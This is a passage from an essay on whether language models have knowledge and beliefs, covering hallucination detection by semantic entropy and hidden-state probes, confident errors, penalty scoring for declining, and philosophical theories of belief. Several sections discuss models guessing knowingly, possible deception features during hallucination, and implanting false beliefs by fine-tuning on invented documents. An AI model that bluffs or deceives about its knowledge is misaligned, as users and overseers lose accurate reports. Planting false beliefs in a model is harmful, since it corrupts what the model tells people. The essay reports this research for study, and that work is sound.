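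Later models can still contradict themselves when asked what they know. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal. When the same question followed the words "Do you know the answer?", the model answered that it didn't. In another case, it answered that it didn't know when asked directly, but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. Its statements about what it knew were poor evidence in both directions, like those of the woman at the quiz. Further training made its responses to the two wordings agree in both cases.

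### Asking many times

Another method measures how much a model's answers vary instead of using its stated confidence. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) had models answer each question ten times. Another program then grouped the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implied the other. For a question about France's capital, "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer.

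Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over these groups. If *p*ₘ is the share of answers with meaning *m*, a simple version of it is

*H* = −Σₘ *p*ₘ ln *p*ₘ

If all ten answers mean Canberra, *H* is 0. If five give one date and five give another, it is 0.69, and if all ten dates are different, it is 2.30. When *H* is high, the model's answer is likely to be arbitrary.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of tasks and models, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.79. A version that ignored meaning and treated every wording as a different answer scored 0.69, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70. The method sometimes grouped answers badly. For example, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different launch dates for a television service, and so wrongly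 flagged the answer as unreliable.

The more serious limitation is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. If it has learned a false date for a museum's opening from a careless website and repeats it every time, the semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method isn't suited to such consistent errors. They intend it to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

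Semantic entropy compares the meanings of answers from ten separate runs, and a model producing one answer has no access to the other nine. A researcher who uses it to identify a guess therefore hasn't shown that the model could do so on its own. But if researchers give the model other answers it has produced, as Kadavath and colleagues did with five, it can use disagreement among them as evidence that it is guessing.

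### Reading the hidden states

Researchers can use a probe to look for signs of error within a single run. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was right, using four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and ten sets of questions. How well the probes did this depended heavily on which token's hidden state they read. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the most useful signal is at "Hartford", not at the end of the sentence.

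On trivia questions, the probe for one Mistral model had an AUROC of 0.85 when it read the tokens that gave the answer, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the response. The best method using only the model's output probabilities scored 0.75. The probe scored 0.76 even when it read the end of the question, before the model began its answer, so some of the signal relates to the question rather than the particular answer the model gives.

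Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model has several signals of correctness for different skills, rather than a single, general one. When they trained a probe on one task and tested it on another, it seldom did better than the output probabilities. It transferred best between tasks that needed similar skills, such as recalling different kinds of facts.

They also had the models answer each trivia question 30 times and trained probes on the hidden states to recognise different patterns of answers. The probes were good at picking out questions to which a model gave many different answers (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90), but much worse at picking out those to which it kept giving the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67). Consistent errors are therefore hard to recognise from the hidden states as well as from repeated answers.

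Even a perfect probe wouldn't answer the internalist's question. A blood test can show that a man is short of iron when he has no idea that he is, and a probe may similarly detect a signal that has no effect on the model's answer. To show that the model has some access to the signal, researchers have to show that the signal affects its behavior. In the experiments on familiar and unfamiliar names, researchers changed one such signal and found that the model became more or less likely to answer.

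### Confident errors

Consistent errors might be unavoidable if the training text was wrong. But models can also be confidently wrong about facts they have stored. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) started with questions a model repeatedly answered correctly. They then added a short introduction, such as a child's request for help with a big school project, and kept the questions the model now answered wrongly.

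The researchers measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead over the second most probable one, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the confidence threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still scored above the threshold. In the chat version of one Mistral model, about a fifth of the wrong answers began with a token that the model had given a probability of at least 90%.

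Simhi and colleagues compared two introductions and found that the same questions tended to produce confident errors after both, so these errors weren't just noise. For a Llama model on trivia, the overlap was 27%, compared with about 4% for random selections of its errors. A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters was at least as confident in its errors as one with 9 billion.

One of the introductions makes these results harder to interpret. It describes a test that Alice and Bob only need to pass, and includes advice to guess rather than leave a blank. Bob, who is described as less smart than Alice, gives the answers. A model that gives a high probability to a wrong answer might therefore be predicting well what Bob would write. The request for help with a school project doesn't invite this reading as easily, but it led to confident errors too. The first-token probability is also only a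 rough guide to confidence in a fact.

The findings show that high output probability is not a sure sign that a model's answer is right. People can also feel certain and be wrong, so an internalist who required an unmistakable sign of knowledge would have to deny most human knowledge too.

### When declining pays

A model might be able to recognise its guesses and give them anyway, because it learned to do so from tests that reward only correct answers. Kalai and colleagues propose changing the tests. Their instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

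*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Someone who is 60% likely to be right would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average by answering, so they do better to decline. The table shows how the expected score changes with the penalty.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 50%) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 75%) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 90%) |
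|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |

With no penalty, even a random birthday is worth guessing. Any penalty in the table makes it a bad bet.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues used this scoring to test Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

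As a simple check, the researchers had the model answer twice, asked it whether its two answers agreed, and counted it as declining to answer if it said they didn't. Under ordinary instructions, this cut Gemini's wrong answers from 28% of the questions to 9%, while its right answers fell from 71% to 61%. The answers it still gave were therefore right 87% of the time instead of 72%. The check would lower the model's score on a test that counts only right answers.

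The results for a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, are the clearest evidence that a model's choice to decline can track what it has stored. Under ordinary instructions, it declined 63% of the questions and was right on 43% of those it answered. When told to make its best guess, it answered almost everything. Its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of all questions, and its wrong ones from 20.8% to 76.7%. If it did about as well as before on the questions it had already been answering, it was right on only about 9% of those it had declined. So it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, though it was also wrong on more than half of those it chose to answer.

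Like GPT-5-mini, the older model o4-mini was trained to reason before answering. Under ordinary instructions, it declined fewer than 3% of the questions and got 77% wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that the company's earlier reasoning models declined more often than comparable models without such training, perhaps because they could use the reasoning steps to recognise that they didn't know. But o4-mini's results suggest that the ability to reason doesn't by itself make a model decline.

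Models also differ in how they respond to questions about things that don't exist. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test in which 57 models classified 200 invented species and could answer "NA" if they didn't recognise one. GPT-5-nano treated an invented species as real 0.5% of the time, while a small Llama model did so 92% of the time. Overall, about a third of the responses were wrong in this way. But a model that answered "NA" to everything would get a perfect score on invented species, so we also need to know how each model does on real ones.

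A model doesn't have to store much to recognise that it lacks a fact, which may help explain how a model as small as GPT-5-nano did best. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one that has learned a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

### Whether models guess on purpose

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, Scott Alexander argues that models say false things for the same reason students do. When he didn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question at school, he chose "C". But he never wrote "John Smith" when asked who had negotiated the purchase of southern Arizona, although it might have earned him a point. A model has no shame, so it guesses even when it is very unlikely to be right. Alexander is replying to people who think hallucinations are so unlike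 human mistakes that only a blind pattern-matcher could make them.

Alexander's description fits GPT-5-mini quite well, since it declined many questions under ordinary instructions and guessed when told to. It fits pretraining less well, because pretraining penalizes a model for being too sure of a wrong answer, while Alexander writes that training rewards right guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones. If a model has no information about a birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its penalty is about 5.9 whichever date is correct. If it puts 90% on one date and spreads the rest evenly, its average penalty is about 8.2. So pretraining rewards a model for giving each date the probability its information supports. The guess comes when the software picks one of those dates and the model continues as if it were correct. Alexander's explanation works better for later training aimed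 at tests that count only right answers.

Alexander also reports that features related to deception become active while a model hallucinates, which he takes to show that the model "knows what it's doing". That would be strong evidence for his view, but studies that look for signs of error in hidden states don't establish deception. Orgad and colleagues' probes predict whether an answer is wrong, which could reflect uncertainty rather than deception. Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, found that the hidden states of LLaMA models differ between genuine and made-up answers, but that difference doesn't show an intention to mislead either.

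Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Karpathy with a paper he didn't write, apparently because recognizing his name kept it from declining to answer. That looks more like misplaced confidence than bluffing. If a feature that researchers associate with deception is active during an error, it may be responding to falsehood or fiction in general. A better test would be to suppress the feature and see whether the model stopped inventing answers and admitted ignorance instead.

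Alexander meant to call hallucinations "lies", but friends talked him out of it because the model has no better answer to hide. That reasoning fits a question about an unrecorded birthday, but not the errors that Simhi and colleagues studied. Those models had repeatedly given a better answer when the prompt was worded differently, so some falsehoods are more like slips than guesses.

Where Alexander is right, his account supports the case that models know things. A student who bluffs on one exam question may still know the answer to the next, and she can usually tell which answer she knows and which she is guessing. The answer she remembered isn't a guess just because she wrote both to get marks.

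### A calibrated guess is still a guess

A model's confidence can help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, even if it produces both by the same process of predicting tokens. If a model is right 95% of the time when it is confident and 15% of the time when it isn't, its confident answers aren't right merely by accident. This is a direct problem for the shared-process argument. If the model also declines to answer when its confidence is low, it has something like the toddler's ability to behave differently when she remembers and when she doesn't.

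But a model can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything. Kalai and colleagues note that a model could get every question wrong and still be perfectly calibrated if it gave each answer a confidence of 0%. Kadavath and colleagues give another example, which they credit to the researcher Owain Evans, in which a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that guessed at random and reported 74% confidence would have excellent calibration, because 74 of the 100 numbers are composite.

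High confidence isn't enough to distinguish knowledge from a guess. A model with no information about Kalai's birthday could be 99.7% confident that he was not born on 3 July, since 364 of the 365 possible dates are other days. The statement is true and the confidence is well calibrated, but the model doesn't know it, just as someone with a raffle ticket doesn't know that the ticket will lose. The model might be equally confident that Canberra is the capital of Australia. If it knows that, it is because its answer and its confidence both depend on a fact it has stored, whereas its confidence about Kalai depends only on the number of days in a year.

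## Whether a model has beliefs, and whether knowledge needs them

A thermometer's reading can be accurate because it responds to the temperature, yet few people think the thermometer knows how warm it is. One reason is that it has no beliefs. A language model might not have any either. Process reliabilism is a theory about when beliefs are justified, and most other accounts of knowledge also require a belief. So on these accounts, even if a model's answer "Canberra" comes from a reliable process and isn't right by luck, it expresses knowledge only if the model believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

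Belief could also separate a model's knowledge from its guesses. Fierro and colleagues discuss the philosopher Crispin Sartwell's view that knowledge is simply true belief. On this view, a lucky guess isn't knowledge because a guess isn't a belief. A model that believed Canberra was the capital but only guessed at birthdays would know the capital and not the birthdays, even if it produced both answers by predicting text.

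### Three theories of belief

According to representational theories, to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it as true and plays the right part in reasoning and action. To find out whether a model believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, we would look inside the network for a state that represents this fact, then check whether the model uses that state.

On dispositional theories, people believe something if they are disposed to behave as if it were true. A woman who believes it is raining will tend to take an umbrella, close the windows and say so if asked. A model that believed Canberra was Australia's capital would name it however we worded the question. It would also correct a user who wrote that the capital was Sydney, and choose a flight to Canberra when booking a trip to the parliament.

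Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that something has beliefs if its behavior is complex enough that beliefs and desires best explain it. Its internal workings don't directly matter. Goldstein and Levinstein stress that interpretationists must attribute beliefs and desires together. Taking an umbrella is a sign that someone believes it is raining only if they want to stay dry. So an interpretationist would ask both whether a model gets its facts right and whether it has goals.

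### Which country is south of Rwanda

In an example from Shanahan's *Talking about large language models* (2024), Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it's Burundi. A chatbot then gives her the same answer. Shanahan accepts that Alice might casually say both of them knew, but argues that a basic chatbot doesn't really know.

Shanahan argues that when we ask a model who first walked on the Moon, we are in an important sense asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human writing. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question, just as "little star" is a good answer when the prompt is "Twinkle, twinkle". The fact that only the first answer is about the world matters only to the people who read them. Knowing that "Burundi" is a likely next word is therefore not the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

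That is correct, but a model might do both. The "just an X" fallacy that Cappelen and Dever (2025) describe in *Going Whole Hog* is much the same as the redescription fallacy. A hundred-dollar bill, for example, is dyed linen and cotton, and it is also worth a hundred dollars. Their examples come mostly from journalists and bloggers. Shanahan is more careful and allows that a network might develop mechanisms that we could be tempted to describe as knowledge or belief. But he argues that no such mechanism can be sensitive to whether a sentence is true, because the model has no access to the world.

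Some of a language model's internal states are connected with truth, and some affect what the model does, even though it never compares its answer with the world. Orgad and colleagues could often predict from a model's hidden states whether its answer was right, and other researchers made models decline questions by changing states that respond to unfamiliar names.

Shanahan has a better argument, based on what believers can do. Bob can look at a map, ask a geographer or change his mind. Shanahan holds that a system can have beliefs about the world only if it can update its beliefs in the light of evidence, and a chatbot that only exchanges text with a user can't do this properly. But he concedes that "belief" is "a little less misleading" for a system that consults outside sources. He first made the argument in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. Many chatbots can now search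 the web, so by his own standard the case against belief is weaker than it was. However, he also thinks that the natural setting for talk of belief is among creatures who share a world and learned language together.

The philosopher Grace Helton has argued for a similar requirement, that a belief must be able to change in response to strong contrary evidence. This looks like a problem for models, whose weights stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still respond to evidence within a conversation. They suggest that it might have occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment, even if the fixed information in its weights doesn't amount to belief. If so, the model would believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda only once someone raised the subject, whereas Bob believes it even when he is asleep.

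### Inside an Othello program

Goldstein and Levinstein begin their own case with representation, taking five conditions for it from leading theories. A state that represents something should carry information about it, affect what the system does, and take part in something like ordinary reasoning. Its structure should mirror the structure of what it represents, and it should have arisen through selection, as traits do in evolution.

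They illustrate several of these conditions with Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The lists looked like "F5 D6 C3" and didn't describe the rules or the board, but the model still tended to produce legal moves. Li's team trained probes to read from its hidden states whether each square was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

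The researchers tested whether the model itself used the board position, since the probes could have computed it from a record of the moves. They changed the hidden states to correspond to a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed as well. The model also did well in games from a part of Othello that its training had left out, so it hadn't just memorised games.

In similar work on the real world, researchers read the locations of cities and the dates of events from the hidden states of Llama 2 models trained only on text. In another experiment, GPT-3 was given a few examples linking the names of reddish colours to numerical codes, and could then match codes to names for blues. It had apparently learned from text how the colours relate to one another.

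Later work is less favourable, suggesting that Othello-GPT chooses its moves using thousands of separate rules of thumb rather than a few general principles. Goldstein and Levinstein also admit that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of their conditions to a degree, though they think models meet them much better.

A model may represent something without believing it. If a model continues a Sherlock Holmes story, it may represent Holmes as living in Baker Street, but it doesn't follow that it believes he existed. Human readers can also represent him this way without believing he existed. To show that a model has beliefs, we need evidence that it treats some of what it represents as true.

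### Implanting false facts

In 2024, Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions for deciding whether an internal state represents something like belief. The state should be accurate, so that on subjects the model has learned well, the statements it marks as true are mostly true. It should be coherent, so that if it marks "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true, it marks the denial as false. It should be uniform, working the same way for capitals, films and chemistry. And the model must use the state in producing its output, so that changing the state changes what the model does.

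The experiments described earlier give mixed evidence on whether models meet these conditions. Orgad and colleagues' probes were often accurate but seldom transferred well from one kind of task to another, which counts against uniformity. The interventions on familiar and unfamiliar names are good evidence that the model uses the states involved, but those states concern whether it recognises a name, not whether a particular statement is true. A model might therefore have belief-like states about some subjects and not others, or several kinds of state that each perform some of the functions of belief.

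Another approach is to give a model a false belief and test how deeply the model holds it. In 2025, Stewart Slocum and colleagues trained models on many invented documents consistent with a false claim. They then checked whether the claim affected the model's answers to questions several steps removed from it, whether the model still accepted the claim after examining it critically or being challenged, and whether probes showed that the model represented it much as it represented true claims.

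The implanted facts often passed these tests. Stating a false fact in the prompt, or editing it directly into the weights, worked much less well. Even with training on documents, facts that contradicted basic world knowledge were often fragile, and probes could distinguish them from facts the model had learned normally.

These results are hard to explain if a model stores each claim only as a sentence to repeat. Someone who learned a false date by rote might repeat it when asked, but wouldn't use it to work out someone's age. A critic could still object that a model trained on many documents has learned how a large body of text would continue if the claim were true. But if the model applies the claim in new situations and defends it when challenged, it has much of what a dispositional theory requires for belief. The experiment also shows that such a state isn't enough for knowledge, since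 the researchers made sure the claims were false.

### Goals that change with the prompt

Goldstein and Levinstein's question is partly about representation and partly about whether models have robust dispositions to act. They regard the second part as still open.

They don't think a model's lack of a body settles whether it has beliefs. A person who could act only by writing could still have beliefs and desires, and some models control robots anyway. Coding agents, in which a model writes and runs programs, can divide a large task into smaller ones, test the results and revise the plan when something fails. It is natural to explain this by saying that the agent believes there is a fault in the code and wants to fix it.

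But the agent's goals come from the user's instructions, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious problem is instability. A small change in the wording of a prompt can greatly change a model's behavior, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing a single goal.

They suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. An agent playing chess with you wants to win, and the one that wrote you a poem yesterday had no interest in chess. The second is that the model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers may vary because it doesn't always output what it believes.

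Knowledge of facts, though, may not require so much stability. A model's style and apparent aims can change from one conversation to the next while its answer about Australia's capital stays the same. Calderon and colleagues found that answers about less familiar facts are less stable when questions are reworded. A dispositional theorist could say that the model believes the familiar facts and only partly believes the less familiar ones. An interpretationist could object that nothing can have any beliefs unless it also has desires. That objection seems reasonable for an encyclopedia, but less obviously so for a system that carries out a long plan, even if someone else chose its goal.

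### A chess player that breaks the rules

A chatbot can state all the rules of chess and then make an illegal move. In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, Broersen (2025) takes this as a sign that the information a model can state doesn't guide its behaviour.

Broersen accepts that models have knowledge in the practical sense that a book contains knowledge. A model's output often reflects how the world is, and would have been different if the world had been different. But Broersen thinks it is hard to see how a model could believe anything. Believing a claim involves committing to it despite uncertainty, and Broersen finds neither commitment nor hesitation in a model.

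A traditional knowledge-based program bases its decisions on the facts it has stored, so changing the facts changes the decisions. Broersen argues that a chatbot's statements and actions are not connected in this way. For example, the model learned to state the rules of chess from books about the game, and to play from records of games. Its moves usually agree with the rules it states only because the people who wrote the books and played the games followed the same rules.

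Broersen imagines training a model on books that state a game's rules wrongly but record only legal games, to show that the model's descriptions of the rules aren't connected to its play. The model would play correctly while describing the wrong rules, and nothing in it would detect the conflict. Broersen thinks we can see that token prediction allows this without training such a model.

However, the thought experiment shows at most that a model *could* have this fault, not that every model does. If a pupil learned French grammar from a bad textbook but learned to speak from her French mother, her statements about grammar would conflict with her speech. That wouldn't show that knowledge of grammar never guides what people say.

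Broersen also concedes in a footnote that when a developer puts instructions in the prompt, the model's behavior does depend on what those instructions state. This concession weakens the argument, because many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer and then continue from that text. A model that first writes down how a bishop moves can use that statement to choose its move, just as it can use an instruction from the developer. It may still fail to do so, but token prediction would not make that failure inevitable.

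People also fail to act on what they know, as doctors who smoke do. Broersen replies that people who notice such a conflict give reasons or excuses and then tend to change either their behavior or their view of themselves, whereas a chatbot apologizes because it was trained to. This difference is real where it holds, but a doctor who never resolves the conflict still knows that smoking causes cancer. So a model's failure to act on information isn't enough to show that it lacks knowledge or belief.

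### Starting from what a chatbot does

Cappelen and Dever argue that this debate should start with simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understood a question and answered it. They think most of it starts in the wrong place, with a theory of belief or the details of the neural network. In their view, mental capacities are connected, so we can infer others from understanding and answering. Something that understands a question and answers it presumably has beliefs about the subject and some aim in replying. They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and knowledge.

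They also reject the objection that a model can't know anything because it has no justification. They think models have evidence that justifies their beliefs, and that it is a fallacy to infer from poor performance that something has no mind. Children invent things, give irrelevant answers and refuse to defend what they say, but we don't doubt that they have thoughts. This argument resembles the parity reply, but it is about having a mind rather than having knowledge.

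A sceptic will probably object to the opening observation because we also say that a website answered our question, and Alice might remark that Wikipedia knew where Burundi was. Shanahan regards her remark as a figure of speech. Cappelen and Dever argue that what we say about ChatGPT isn't metaphor, loose talk or pretence. But even if they are right, people can mean something literally and be mistaken. Someone who doubts that a chatbot has beliefs will also doubt that it literally understood the question, or will say that it "answered" only in the sense that a calculator does.

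The observation still has some weight. Unlike a calculator, a chatbot can use the rest of the conversation to tell what an ambiguous question means, and it can explain its answer in other words. The more a system does that we normally take to show understanding, the more a sceptic needs to explain what is missing. But the fact that a chatbot answers questions doesn't tell us which of its answers express beliefs. When researchers repeatedly asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, it answered with a different wrong date each time.

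### Knowledge as a set of abilities

In 2024, Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul proposed that language models have "instrumental knowledge", the ability to succeed at certain tasks by predicting text. They distinguish this from people's "worldly" knowledge, which draws on structured models of the world, and suggest that language models might acquire some of that too. On this proposal, a model that reliably completes sentences about geography could have instrumental knowledge of it, and we could say so without first settling whether the model has beliefs.

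Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don’t know anything*, reply that a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. They argue that the people who make and use these tools have knowledge but the tools don't, and that the same is true of language models, which perform our tasks and have none of their own.

Goddu and colleagues also argue that prediction can't lead to an understanding of causes. Suppose someone sees coloured lights on a wall, always in the order green, yellow, red. She can predict that green will come after red without realising that a traffic light outside produces the colours, or knowing what would change them. People learn about causes by acting on the world, and Goddu and colleagues think that no amount of prediction could replace this.

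The example supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. The woman doesn't know what causes the pattern, but after watching it long enough she surely knows that green comes next. A model might similarly know that Canberra is Australia's capital without understanding what makes a city a capital. Coding agents also do more than observe, since they change a program, run it and see what happens.

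Comparing a model to a tool doesn't settle the question either. A guide dog works for its owner's purposes, yet it can know the way home. Goddu and colleagues could reply that the dog, unlike a model, is a living animal with needs and aims of its own. But then the question is whether something without needs can know anything, and calling the model a tool doesn't answer that.

Even if Yildirim and Paul's proposal survives these objections, it may not show that a model has propositional knowledge. Succeeding at a task is closer to knowing how to do something than to knowing that something is the case. A parrot that learned to squawk "Canberra" whenever it heard "capital of Australia" would succeed at one narrow task, but we wouldn't say that it knew anything about Australia. A defender of instrumental knowledge has to explain how wide the range of tasks must be before success amounts to propositional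 knowledge.

### Five definitions and a platypus

Whether a model passes a test for knowledge can depend on which definition of knowledge the test uses. Fierro and colleagues turned five philosophical definitions into tests for language models. As an example, they asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024, questions about the sentence "Platypuses are mammals."

| Definition | What the model must do | Result |
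|---|---|---|
| True belief | Be confident of the fact and of everything that follows from it, and of nothing that contradicts it | Failed |
| Justified true belief | Be confident of the fact, with a justification that researchers can identify | Passed |
| Knowledge as basic | Have the fact in a store of known facts | Not tested |
| Intellectual virtue | Believe the fact only because of an aim at truth | Not tested |
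| Useful prediction | Be confident of the fact and, usually, of the relevant things that follow from it | Passed |

The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. Fierro and colleagues concluded that it had contradicted itself and so didn't have the first kind of knowledge. It had the last kind, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals and so leads to few wrong predictions. When they asked it to explain step by step why platypuses are mammals, it gave correct reasons, which they accepted as a justification.

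The failure isn't very convincing. People say that birds fly while knowing that penguins don't, because such generalisations allow exceptions. "Mammals don't lay eggs" can work the same way. In its longer explanation, the model called egg-laying a difference from "most other mammals" and described a group of mammals that lay eggs, so it could evidently make the exception that its one-line answer left out.

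The first test would also be too strict for people. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. People who accept the axioms of arithmetic, for example, don't believe every theorem that follows from them. The test might be more useful if it required a model to accept only fairly obvious consequences and to resolve contradictions when someone pointed them out. That version would be closer to what Shanahan and Broersen think is missing.

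The justification test has the opposite weakness, since a model can produce good reasons that had nothing to do with its answer, as people often do. Fierro and colleagues note that researchers have to verify the steps, but correct steps aren't necessarily the ones that led to the answer. The two definitions they didn't test are hard to apply. If a model's "store of known facts" includes whatever it outputs, then it knows everything it gets right, so they recommend using other definitions. To test for virtue, they suggest finding out whether a model recalled a fact or guessed it. That would at least distinguish the Canberra answer from a lucky guess at a birthday, though recalling a fact isn't the same as aiming at the truth.

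### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The respondents read a fictional story in which scientists had proved that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then rated five statements about what it takes to know this.

Most of the philosophers (62%) and computer scientists (57%) agreed with the virtue definition. The two groups differed more on whether true belief is enough for knowledge. About half of the philosophers disagreed that it is, while about half of the computer scientists agreed. The researchers also asked whether language models have knowledge.

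| Question | Answer | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do models have knowledge now? | Yes | 11% | 34% |
| | No | 54% | 31% |
| Could models have knowledge in theory? | Yes | 24% | 55% |
| | No | 33% | 21% |

The rest were undecided, thought the question unclear or gave some other answer. Philosophers were much more sceptical than computer scientists, but the groups were small, with about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists. The difference between 34% and 31% of the computer scientists is about one person. The researchers recruited volunteers through mailing lists and personal contacts, who may not have been typical of either profession.

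The survey is also more than two years old. Fierro and colleagues published it in October 2024, so the answers about models "now" concern models from that year or earlier. In both groups, more people thought models could have knowledge than thought they already did. Some respondents might answer differently about current models, but presumably not the third of the philosophers who thought no model could ever have knowledge.

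### Knowing without believing

A few philosophers think knowledge doesn't require belief. If they are right, a model might know things even if it has no beliefs. In 1966, Colin Radford described a man who insists he doesn't know any English history. Someone asks him when Queen Elizabeth I died, and he answers 1603, thinking he is only guessing. He gets this and other dates right because he learned them long ago, though he has forgotten doing so. Radford held that the man knows when she died but doesn't believe it, since he has no confidence in his answer.

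Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel tested whether other people share this judgment. In one of their stories, published in 2013, a student called Kate has studied hard for a history exam and learned the date of Elizabeth's death. When she reaches the question, she panics and her mind goes blank. She writes 1603, which feels to her like just a guess. When asked whether Kate knew the date, 87% of participants said yes. When asked whether she believed that Elizabeth died in 1603, only 37% said yes.

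David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer replied that participants may have taken "believe" to mean what Kate was consciously thinking during the exam. When Rose and Schaffer specified that they meant a belief she might still have stored in her mind, most people said she had one. This explanation seems plausible, because Kate would presumably have given the date confidently the day before. If it is right, her case shows only that people can know something without feeling sure of it. Even if most people do separate knowledge from belief, that is evidence about how they use the words, and philosophers may have good reasons to refine that usage.

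Either reading would make it easier for a model to have knowledge. If Kate knew the date without believing it, a model's lack of beliefs wouldn't prevent it from knowing things. If she had a stored belief but no feeling of conviction, a model's lack of such feelings wouldn't show that it has no beliefs.

Some kinds of knowledge don't look much like ordinary belief. English speakers know that "a big red bus" sounds right and "a red big bus" sounds wrong, though most couldn't state the rule. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. Roughly, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if a single internal cause explains all the cases in which it behaves as the rule describes. This definition fits grammar better than isolated facts such as the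 capital of Australia, but it offers a way to test for a kind of knowledge without first proving that a model has beliefs.

Even if knowledge doesn't require belief, not everything that stores facts knows them. An encyclopedia may record that Elizabeth died in 1603, but Kate, once she calms down, can combine that year with the month of her death, March, and her birth in September 1533 to work out that Elizabeth lived to 69. A language model can often do this too, which makes it more like Kate than like the encyclopedia, whether or not it believes the answer.
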